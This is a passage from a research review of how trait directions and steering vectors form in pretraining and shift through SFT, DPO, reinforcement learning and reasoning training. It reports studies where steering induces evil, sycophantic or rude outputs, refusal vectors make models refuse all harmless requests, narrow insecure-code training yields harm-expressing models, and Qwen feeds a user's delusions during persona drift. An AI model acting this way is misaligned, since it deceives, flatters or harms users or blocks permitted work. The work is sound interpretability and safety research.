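| Fine-tuning before the test | None for base checkpoints | Brief fine-tuning on conversations |

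The first principal component is the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most. It can differ from the average of those differences, so it can miss a trait that the difference in means would find. She and colleagues say that a difference in means can produce similar maps of how strongly each layer represents an emotion, but they did not compare how well the two directions steer the model.

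A fixed multiplier is harder to defend because the relative strength of steering changes whenever the norm of the residual stream does. She and colleagues also explored strengths and layers on CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the last checkpoint, and had the judge treat CrystalChat's steered answer as a 10 when scoring the others. These choices favor late checkpoints, and an early checkpoint might have responded to anger steering at a different strength or layer.

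The fine-tuning may matter most. She and colleagues needed it because base checkpoints gave meaningless replies in their chat setup, but training on polite conversations could also make anger harder to bring out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied impoliteness vectors from OLMo-3 base checkpoints to the SFT model. Vectors from before 415 billion tokens had little effect, while the vector from 1.25 trillion tokens added 11.5 points. So rudeness in a chat-tuned model also depends on directions taken from checkpoints after several hundred billion tokens, the same range as anger in CrystalCoder. The comparison is rough because She and colleagues extracted and tested each vector in the same lightly tuned checkpoint.

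Differences in method could therefore explain most of the conflict. Some of it may be real, because anger directions looked like noise in every layer before 48% of CrystalCoder's pretraining, which the choice of steering strength can't explain. Both studies agree that traits become steerable at different times, and that being able to express a trait is not the same as being steerable toward it.

### Why pretraining might produce trait directions

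Base models form directions for traits such as evil and honesty even though nobody rewards them for having those traits. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that they form one for truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects unreliable text can predict the next words better. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. The same reasoning would apply to malice or flattery, because a writer who has been malicious or flattering so far will probably continue to be.

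Ravfogel and colleagues also show how such a direction can arise in a one-layer transformer trained on pairs of made-up facts. The network first memorizes the facts. It then subtracts the stated answer from the memorized one, so the two cancel if the statement is true and leave a remainder if it is false. For example, if every activation has a constant part of length 3 and a false statement adds a remainder of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones. The network then rescales each activation to length 1, so the constant part becomes 3/3 = 1 for true statements and 3/5 = 0.6 for false ones. A linear probe can read that difference, even though the remainders point in many directions.

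Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to see whether a real model also learns facts before truth. They placed factual statements after passages that were entirely true or entirely false, and trained a probe to classify which kind of passage came before.

| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
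| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 (final) | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improves more gradually than in the small network, and it starts improving before memorization levels off. Small differences in the table mean little, since the untrained network scores 0.38 when it should score about 0.5. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the AUROC reaches 0.75 after about 42 billion tokens, 14% of the run. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling creates the signal in Pythia, so the model may separate true from false in some other way. The checkpoint results measure only how well a probe can read truth from the model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested steering only in a finished model, Llama 3 8B, where steering along a truth direction made correct answers more likely after misleading statements.

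### What SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning change

OLMo-3's developers also publish the model after each post-training stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a new persona vector from each version and used it to steer that version.

| Trait | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +16.2 | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
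| Impolite | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |

SFT lowers the effect only for impoliteness, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this drop to the polite style of the example answers. The evil and sycophantic effects peak after SFT and fall at DPO, which trains the model against harmful content, but neither ends up below its level in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that these effects peak after SFT partly because a good vector is easier to extract from a model that follows instructions.

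The vector and the model both change, so the table can't show which is responsible. The transfer experiments help separate the two by applying the same base vector, at the same layer and relative strength, to all three post-trained models. The final base vector raised the SFT model's impoliteness score by 20.0 points, while the SFT model's own vector raised it by only 2.5. So the SFT model can still be steered toward rudeness. Its own vector may work poorly because a model trained on polite answers writes few good examples of rudeness, although the two tests also used different layers and strengths.

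At DPO, the transfer results differed by trait. The evil effect fell for all 15 base vectors, from an average of 11.6 points to 4.1, and the impolite effect also fell for all 15, from 9.4 to 3.3. The sycophantic effect rose for 13 of the 15, and its average rose from 6.2 to 7.2. That one-point rise is too small to show that DPO makes sycophancy easier to steer, but these figures don't suggest that DPO suppresses it. The drop from 41.5 to 26.1 in the table probably reflects the extracted vectors more than how the model responds.

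Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage, changed the vectors' effects little. The final base vector for evil added 12.6 points before this stage and 11.3 after, and the sycophancy vector added 7.7 before and 7.1 after. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that the final stage leaves the effects of personas almost unchanged in OLMo-3 and in Tülu, another openly documented model. Longer reinforcement learning for reasoning could have larger effects.

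Apertus seems to show less suppression, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose steering strengths separately for its base and post-trained models, so the results don't show how the two would compare at equal strength. The final impolite vector had similar effects on both, adding 24.2 points to the base model at a relative strength of 0.15 and 28.7 points to the post-trained model at 0.70, which is nearly five times as strong. For sycophancy, the strength was 0.20 for the base model and 0.50 for the post-trained model.

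### Why does the evil vector have less effect after DPO?

A smaller effect could mean that the direction has become weaker, that the model has acquired an opposing tendency, or that its baseline is lower. A lower baseline can't shrink the effect through simple subtraction, because it leaves more room to rise. It can do so if the response to steering follows an S-shaped curve, as in this simplified model:

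trait score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b + kc))

Here c is the steering strength, b is the model's tendency to show the trait without steering, and k is its sensitivity to steering. With b = −3 and k = 3, steering at c = 1 raises the score from 5 to 50. If b falls to −5, the same steering raises it only from 1 to 12. If b stays at −3 and k halves instead, the score rises from 5 to 18. The two changes look almost the same when measured at a single strength. An opposing tendency that is always present is equivalent to a lower b, even when the unsteered score is already too close to zero for the judge's ratings to show a drop.

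The direction probably hasn't turned away from the base vector at DPO. If it had, a newly extracted evil vector should have kept its full effect, but that effect fell too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found almost no rotation at this stage for a different direction, one that separates prompts about talking to an evaluator from prompts about talking to a real user. In OLMo-3 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, this direction changed at SFT, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 to the base version. The directions extracted after SFT, DPO and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. These cosines are so high partly because the prompts were the same at every stage, while persona vectors also depend on what each model writes.

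DPO doesn't seem to make models less sensitive to steering in general either. Heidari and colleagues found that the effect of steering toward evaluation awareness increased with each training stage, including DPO. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* found that DPO made persona effects 1.8 times as large in OLMo-3, and that this change was closer to a simple rescaling of the earlier effects than the change at SFT was.

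For evil, the evidence fits an opposing tendency better than a weaker direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. It approximates DPO's effect on activations as adding one fixed vector, which could lower b without changing the trait direction or the model's sensitivity. The approximation holds only for small changes, and for whole answers it is exact only at the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ. Steering at several strengths would test this better, because a lower b shifts the response curve sideways while a lower k flattens it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tables give only one strength for each vector in each post-trained model.

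## Which trait directions does post-training keep, and which does it change?

Post-training tends to keep directions that describe a text, such as whether a statement is true. It is more likely to change directions that govern how an assistant responds, such as whether it refuses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both examples in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and two models trained from it. Meta's Instruct model went through all of Meta's post-training, while a different developer trained the Tülu 3 SFT model. Because these two models were trained separately, a difference between them doesn't reveal the effect of any single training stage.

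### Truth and emotion

Du and colleagues gathered true and false statements on six topics, such as which country a city is in. For each topic, they computed a truth direction as a difference in means from the other five topics, then tested it on the omitted one. The table shows how well the Instruct model's own direction and the base model's direction work in the Instruct model.

| Topic | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
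|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The steering effect measures how far the vector flips the model's verdict on a statement. Let d be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". For false statements, where steering should raise d, the measure is

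steering effect = (d after − d before) / (1 − d before)

If steering raises d from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62 / 1.8 = 0.90, or 90% of the largest possible shift. Dividing by this maximum makes models with different baselines easier to compare.

The base direction is within 4 percentage points of the Instruct model's own direction in accuracy and within 0.04 in steering. It transfers equally well to the Tülu SFT model. The result is the same for Mistral 7B, where accuracy on cities is 95.8% with the base direction and 95.9% with the post-trained model's own. Judging short factual statements is a narrow task, though, and a direction for honesty in open conversation might transfer less well.

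Emotion directions also change little. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran every model on the same 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the activations. The similarities between pairs of emotion vectors were nearly the same in base and post-trained models, with agreement above 0.99 at every size.

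The main axis of variation separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the post-trained ones. A weaker axis, which tracks how intense or calm an emotion is, matched human ratings less well after post-training at every model size. The smallest model had the largest drop, from 0.50 to 0.36. Hollowell had decided in advance to disregard changes in correlation below 0.15, so a small but consistent shift could count as no change.

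These results concern how models represent emotions in stories they read, which may differ from how they express emotions themselves. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the original study of these vectors in Anthropic's Claude models also compared base and post-trained versions. That study found that post-training largely preserved activation patterns, with some consistent shifts.

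### Refusal

Du and colleagues computed a refusal vector by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. In each model they chose the layer and token position that worked best. They then added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted the answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".

| Direction added | Refusals by base | Refusals by SFT | Refusals by Instruct |
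|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT | Not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |

The Instruct model's own direction makes it refuse every harmless request, while the base model's direction makes it refuse only 8%. Two other model families show a similar gap. The refusal rates are 75% and 9% in the post-trained Gemma 2 9B, and 68% and 27% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

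The SFT model is an exception to that summary. The base direction makes it refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher rate than in the base model, even though the base and SFT directions have a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is especially prone to refusing and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. Their comparison can't test this, because the Instruct model wasn't trained from the Tülu SFT model. Repeating the experiment on Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint would be a better test.

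The SFT model's refusal direction works almost perfectly in the Instruct model, even though different developers post-trained the two from the same base model. Separate training runs can therefore produce interchangeable refusal directions, which suggests that the base model influences which direction post-training uses.

### Did the direction change, or what activates it?

Some of the apparent change in the refusal direction may come from how it was measured. Du and colleagues used the same plain-text prompts for truth in every model. For refusal, they gave the post-trained models their official chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and gave the base model an improvised dialogue format. The best token position also changed from the fourth from last in the base model to the second from last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model.

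Steering strength may also be a confounder. Du and colleagues added each refusal vector at its original length, so the base vector may have changed the Instruct model's activations less than the model's own vector did. Testing both vectors at several relative strengths would show whether the base vector points in the wrong direction for that model or is just too short.

Post-training also changes what the contrast between harmful and harmless requests captures. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, while the SFT and Instruct models refused 99% and 98%. The contrast therefore mostly separates dangerous topics from safe ones in the base model, but after post-training it also separates refusing from answering.

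Earlier work suggests that base models already have some of the mechanism for refusal. Du and colleagues report that Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that base models refuse some harmful requests, and that refusal directions from post-trained models also work in the base models. If a direction from a post-trained model can make its base model refuse, that direction must have had some connection to refusal before post-training. Post-training may then have taught the model to move along that direction when a request is harmful. Measuring how far harmful requests move a base model along the refusal direction of its post-trained version would help to test this explanation.

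Steering vectors often transfer only partially from a post-trained model to its base. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. In three model groups, vectors from the post-trained model gave the base model 28% to 38% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. These vectors came from optimization instead of a difference in means, so they may depend more on details of the model they were trained on.

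The kind of text used to extract a direction also matters. The 2024 paper that introduced contrastive activation addition reported that vectors extracted from multiple-choice questions were similar in the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The similarity might not extend to free conversation, where the two models behave very differently. A direction can also change when the prompts are identical, as the evaluation-awareness direction in OLMo-3 did at SFT.

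### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents a model's usual assistant character as a whole. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, ghost and hive mind. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to remove answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get role vectors, with separate averages for full and partial performances of a role.

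The first principal component of these vectors is similar in all three models. It runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two models. The models' default answers lie close to the professional end, 3% of the component's range from the extreme. On the next nine components, the default answers lie nearer the middle.

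The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

Assistant Axis = mean(h in default answers) − mean(role vectors)

The difference in means has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means for new models, because their first component may represent something else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses an axis of this kind as a convenient scale for measuring role-play, without assuming that it is the only correct assistant direction.

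Lu and colleagues tested whether this structure exists before post-training by having the base version of Gemma 2 27B process role-playing answers written by the post-trained version. The principal components were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. The base model therefore already distinguishes these characters when it processes their answers, though the test doesn't show that it would write the characters the same way.

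Lu and colleagues also used the post-trained models' Assistant Axis to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models completed sentences such as "My job is to" that didn't indicate who was speaking. When steered toward the Assistant, they more often wrote as therapists or consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. They also continued "I would describe myself as" more often with words such as "friendly" and "helpful". The axis is thus already associated with helpful people in the base models. The researchers think that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

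This is strong evidence that the Assistant Axis draws on something already present in the base model. But the vector came from the post-trained model, so this doesn't test forward transfer. A direct test would extract an axis from text the base model generates, then use it to steer the post-trained model. That would show whether developers could find a usable version of the axis before post-training.

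### Drift along the axis

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model toward the Assistant end of this space but only loosely tethers it there. Steering away from that end made the models more likely to claim to be a person or some other entity, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering toward the Assistant made the models give fewer harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

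The models also moved along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues used other language models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three generally stayed near their default while helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen began to encourage a simulated user's delusions about having awakened it, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

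A model far from its default character can still be harmless. Lu and colleagues asked each model to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it for help with something harmful. The activation's position along the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more likely to give a harmful answer. Position on the axis can therefore show that a model's character has changed without showing which character it has taken on.

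Much of the drift seems to be a response to the latest message rather than a gradual slide. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position along the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. In another conversation, Qwen moved back toward the default when the user asked for practical explanations, and then sometimes refused a harmful request. Post-training may therefore give the model a default it returns to, while still allowing strong cues to move it away.

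Activation capping limits this movement. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector every time, it changes an activation only when its projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum, τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the minimum projection τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 3 moves 2 units toward the Assistant, while one with a projection of 8 stays the same. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of default and role-playing answers. They applied this minimum at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

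Capping reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. It also prevented harmful replies when Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. They chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these kinds of tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. They did not test reasoning models or the strongest models of the time.

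### Does post-training select an existing persona?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a broader account of these findings in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, because predicting text often requires predicting what a person in it will do. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Anthropic's short companion article, *The persona selection model*, says that these refinements happen roughly within the space of existing personas.

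Like Lambert's elicitation theory, this account implies that many trait directions should survive post-training and that the main change should be in the model's default position along them. The Assistant Axis results fit this prediction, though Lindsey worked on both papers, so the theory and its main supporting experiment aren't fully independent. The partial success of base persona vectors in post-trained models fits too. Even the refusal results could fit if post-training changed what moves a model toward refusal more than it changed how refusal works.

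The theory also explains why training on a narrow task can change a model's general character. Training a model to write insecure code, for example, can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. On this view, insecure code is evidence about the kind of character who would write it, and training makes that whole character more likely.

Marks and colleagues cite evidence for this from Wang et al. (2025), who studied GPT-4o with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang et al. found that the feature that most strongly controlled the broader misbehavior was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version.

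Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in this evidence. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Researchers would then find the surviving features more often and overestimate how much of the model post-training leaves unchanged.

Some of Marks and colleagues' own observations also show that post-training changes the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin flip would decide between an ordinary task and a harmful one. In one example, where heads meant the ordinary task, the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 variations of the test. This preference for the ordinary task could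 have leaked from the Assistant into other text, as they suggest, or the network could have acquired it more generally.

Marks and colleagues consider the theory useful but are unsure how complete it is. Longer post-training could give models more opportunity to develop behavior unrelated to any character from pretraining. Post-training grew considerably in 2025, but by early 2026 they hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful.

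### What does post-training add?

Comparisons of base and chat models with sparse dictionaries find some features that appear only after post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each feature has a single activity level for a given text but a separate direction in each model. Comparing the lengths of the two directions indicates where the feature matters:

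score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length]

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5. One with no direction in the base model scores 1 and is a candidate for something new.

The standard way to train a crosscoder makes too many features look new to the chat model. It penalizes the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. It can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. Minder and colleagues checked how well each apparently new feature could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only in the standard crosscoder were also present in the base model.

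A different training method, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, largely avoided the problem. It still found chat-only features, including several for different reasons to refuse, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. Marks and colleagues found that such features make up under 1% of the dictionary, but these features have a large effect on behavior. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 candidate features by how specific they were to the chat model and added the top half to the base model's activations. When they ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, it closed about 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions early in the answer, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

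About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Substituting the chat model's activations at those positions alone worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. Much of what distinguishes a chat model therefore seems to happen where the template marks the start or end of a turn. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing directions from a chat template with directions from plain text.

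Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. For example, a direction that once represented people declining requests might look new because it now responds to the template. Minder and colleagues also studied only one layer in most of their experiments, and the crosscoder missed part of the difference between the models.

SFT may change a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared crosscoders for Qwen models and found that SFT created many highly specific features and removed many old ones, while reinforcement learning left most features in place. These counts depend on how the crosscoder works, for the reasons Minder and colleagues describe. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) adds that repeating the same post-training run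 with a different random seed also changes the model, so differences from the base model should be larger than the differences between seeds. Feature dictionaries also vary, since two autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features.

Two other comparisons support the idea that post-training adds something new. When Du and colleagues copied activations between models during a factual test, those from the base model almost always worked in a post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts while developing new ones. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognize when they are generating text themselves, while base models can't. The further a persona's activations lay from the Assistant's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim text in that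 persona's voice as its own (correlation −0.88). This ability is hard to explain if post-training only selects among existing characters, although it could build on an older ability to recognize authors by style.

### How chat format activates existing mechanisms

Sycophancy provides a more direct test of whether post-training creates a behavior or activates an existing one in conversations. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's claim that the answer is B, and counted how often the models abandoned answers they got right without the cue.

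In three of five models, a few attention heads produced most of these switches. Resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Gupta and colleagues then replaced some of the heads' weights in post-trained models with the base models' weights, and the models followed cues about as often as before. So the difference between the base and post-trained models doesn't come from those weights.

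Post-training changes when the heads become active. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for misleading cues to change. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing misleading cues, it followed such cues about as often as the Tülu SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns to the prompt produced part of this effect without any training.

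In plain text, most base models already followed the cues, and post-training significantly reduced this behavior in four of six models. Testing models only in chat format can therefore make post-training look like the source of sycophancy. The plain-text results support the view that post-training can activate a mechanism from pretraining, though the heads play only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

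A single direction produced a similar change. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations at one early layer from the SFT model's and added the average difference to the base model. The steered base model chose the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model. A random direction didn't increase the rate. However, the steered model was less accurate without cues, and 45 of the test prompts shared a question with the data used to find the direction.

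Later training still affects how strongly models respond to cues. The effect of a cue grew from DPO to the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. But in Meta's Instruct model, which comes from the same base as Tülu 3 8B, a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less than in Tülu's final version.

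## Do trait directions still work in models trained to reason or act as agents?

Trait directions generally still work in reasoning models and agents, but they may need a different strength, layer or token position than in chat models. The clearest reported failure comes from a test that used a narrow range of uncalibrated strengths, so it can't show that the direction has stopped working.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers, because this makes its answers more often correct. Developers can also teach this by distillation, fine-tuning one model on reasoning written by a stronger one. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way from existing Llama and Qwen models. They reason at length even though DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

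### What can written reasoning do to a push?

In a reasoning model, thousands of tokens can separate the prompt from the answer, and the answer depends heavily on those tokens. A vector added only at the end of the prompt may lose its effect as the text grows. A vector added at every token continues to affect the model, but the model can check its work and correct errors the vector caused. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that even a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally recovers in the middle of a steered answer.

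Longer reasoning also gives steering more chances to change a model's conclusions. Suppose a model reasons in 20 steps, and steering has a 5% chance of changing the conclusion of each step. The chance that it changes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the model corrects 90% of these changes, the chance of an uncorrected change falls to 0.5% per step and about 10% overall. Reasoning could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of steering, depending on how many changes the model corrects.

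### A direction that steers Llama but not R1-Distill

*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML 2026 workshop) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 questions covering 11 cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, and the lure rate is the share of responses that choose it.

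They trained a linear probe on activations from just before the model starts writing, then added the probe's direction throughout generation at strengths from −5 to +5, without adjusting the strengths to each model's residual stream. On three categories where the models were vulnerable, Llama's lure rate fell steadily from 69% at −5 to 31% at +5, and none of its answers were incoherent. In R1-Distill, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, and found only small fluctuations. At layer 31, the lure rate varied by 5.0 percentage points across these strengths, with no steady trend.

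R1-Distill had a lure rate of 25.5% on the full benchmark, compared with 33.2% for Llama, and remained highly vulnerable to two of the biases, so a low baseline doesn't explain the failure. By contrast, the reasoning version of OLMo-3 32B had a lure rate of 0.4%, which steering could hardly have lowered. Biased and unbiased cases were still linearly distinguishable in R1-Distill.

But the same steering strength can be a smaller relative push in one model than in another. In some additional tests, Liu and Sreedhar found that steering barely changed R1-Distill's token probabilities while it processed the prompt, so those pushes may have been too weak. A better test would raise the strength until the lure rate changed or the text became incoherent.

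The direction may also have been taken from the wrong position. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe separates the two cases better at some points in the written reasoning than at others, so a direction found before the reasoning starts may fit later tokens badly. In Qwen3-8B, which can reason or answer directly, the directions found before generation did not transfer between the two modes. Liu and Sreedhar leave open whether calibrated steering that changes during the answer, or steering at more layers, would work in R1-Distill.

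### Reasoning models that respond to steering

Vectors extracted from written reasoning can steer R1-Distill models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tested them on 50 new tasks in each model. Adding the vectors increased habits such as backtracking (abandoning a line of thought), expressing uncertainty and testing examples, and subtracting the vectors reduced them. The layers to steer were chosen using estimates of how strongly each one affects the output.

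*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a backtracking direction from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which bias steering failed. It argues that reasoning training repurposes representations the base model already has. But backtracking is a reasoning behavior, and a model could backtrack more often and still reach the same answer.

Persona vectors can also affect a model's reasoning. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted them from the text that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes after its reasoning, then added them while the model was reasoning. In one example, steering toward an "arbiter" persona in the fourth paragraph of its reasoning made the model stop once it had committed to a solution.

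There is better evidence that steering can change a reasoning model's decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) added emotion vectors to Qwen3-4B, which can either reason first or answer directly. With reasoning on, the unsteered model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value when choosing between a sure gain and a gamble. Fear steering made it more cautious, but it still gambled more when the gamble's expected payoff was higher. When prompted for fear instead of steered, the model almost never gambled.

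Tak and colleagues modeled the value of gaining x dollars as x^ρ. The exponent ρ was close to 1 without steering and fell gradually as fear steering grew stronger. A lower ρ can make a small sure gain worth more than a gamble with a higher average payoff. For example, with ρ = 1, a 10% chance of $100 is worth 10 and a sure $5 is worth 5. If ρ were 0.5, the gamble would be worth 1 and the sure $5 about 2.2.

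With reasoning switched off, steering was reportedly largely cosmetic on many tasks, so written reasoning seems to have strengthened the effect of the emotion vectors. But the model was less consistent without reasoning, which makes any effect on its choices harder to detect. Even with reasoning on, steering had no reliable effect on some tasks, including one on stereotyping. Most of these results come from a single small model.

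Reasoning can also undo steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model refused to write evil examples. It instead took one from a public version fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 61.6 out of 100. The standard deviation was 44 points, so many answers must have scored near one end of the scale or the other. When the model still refused, its written reasoning had begun to move toward harmful content, then returned to safety policy. The experiment had no random vectors as controls, but it suggests that a direction can work even when the model won't write the examples needed to find it.

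In that study, the best layer was most often layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b and layer 20 in Qwen3-8B. Steering raised general personality and style traits by an average of 11.3 points in gpt-oss-20b and 21.4 in Qwen3-8B. Both are reasoning models, so the gap can't come simply from whether a model reasons. They differ in size, family and other training.

### Vectors that carry mathematical skill

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained its math vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. It left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a vector added at each layer. The table shows how well the vectors transferred between related models. A score of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they did harm.

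| Model that gave the vectors | Model that received them | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | No Math model |
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | No Math model |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | No Math model |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | No Math model |

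Vectors from base models work fairly well in the Instruct models, and better than Instruct vectors work in base models. Part of this difference could come from the scoring, because each score is the recipient model's improvement as a share of what it gains from its own vectors. If a base model gains more from its own vectors, the same improvement gives it a lower score.

These vectors affect mathematical skill rather than a behavioral trait, and part of their effect is surprisingly simple. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only for the last layer mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about 75% of that vector's improvement. A sycophancy vector would have to do something quite different. None of the models in the table are long-reasoning models like R1-Distill, so the table doesn't test whether directions still work after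 that kind of training.

In the study, steering at an early layer shifts later activations in a fairly consistent direction, but that direction is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for the later layer. Steering at a different layer may therefore require extracting a new vector there.

### From chat to agent tasks

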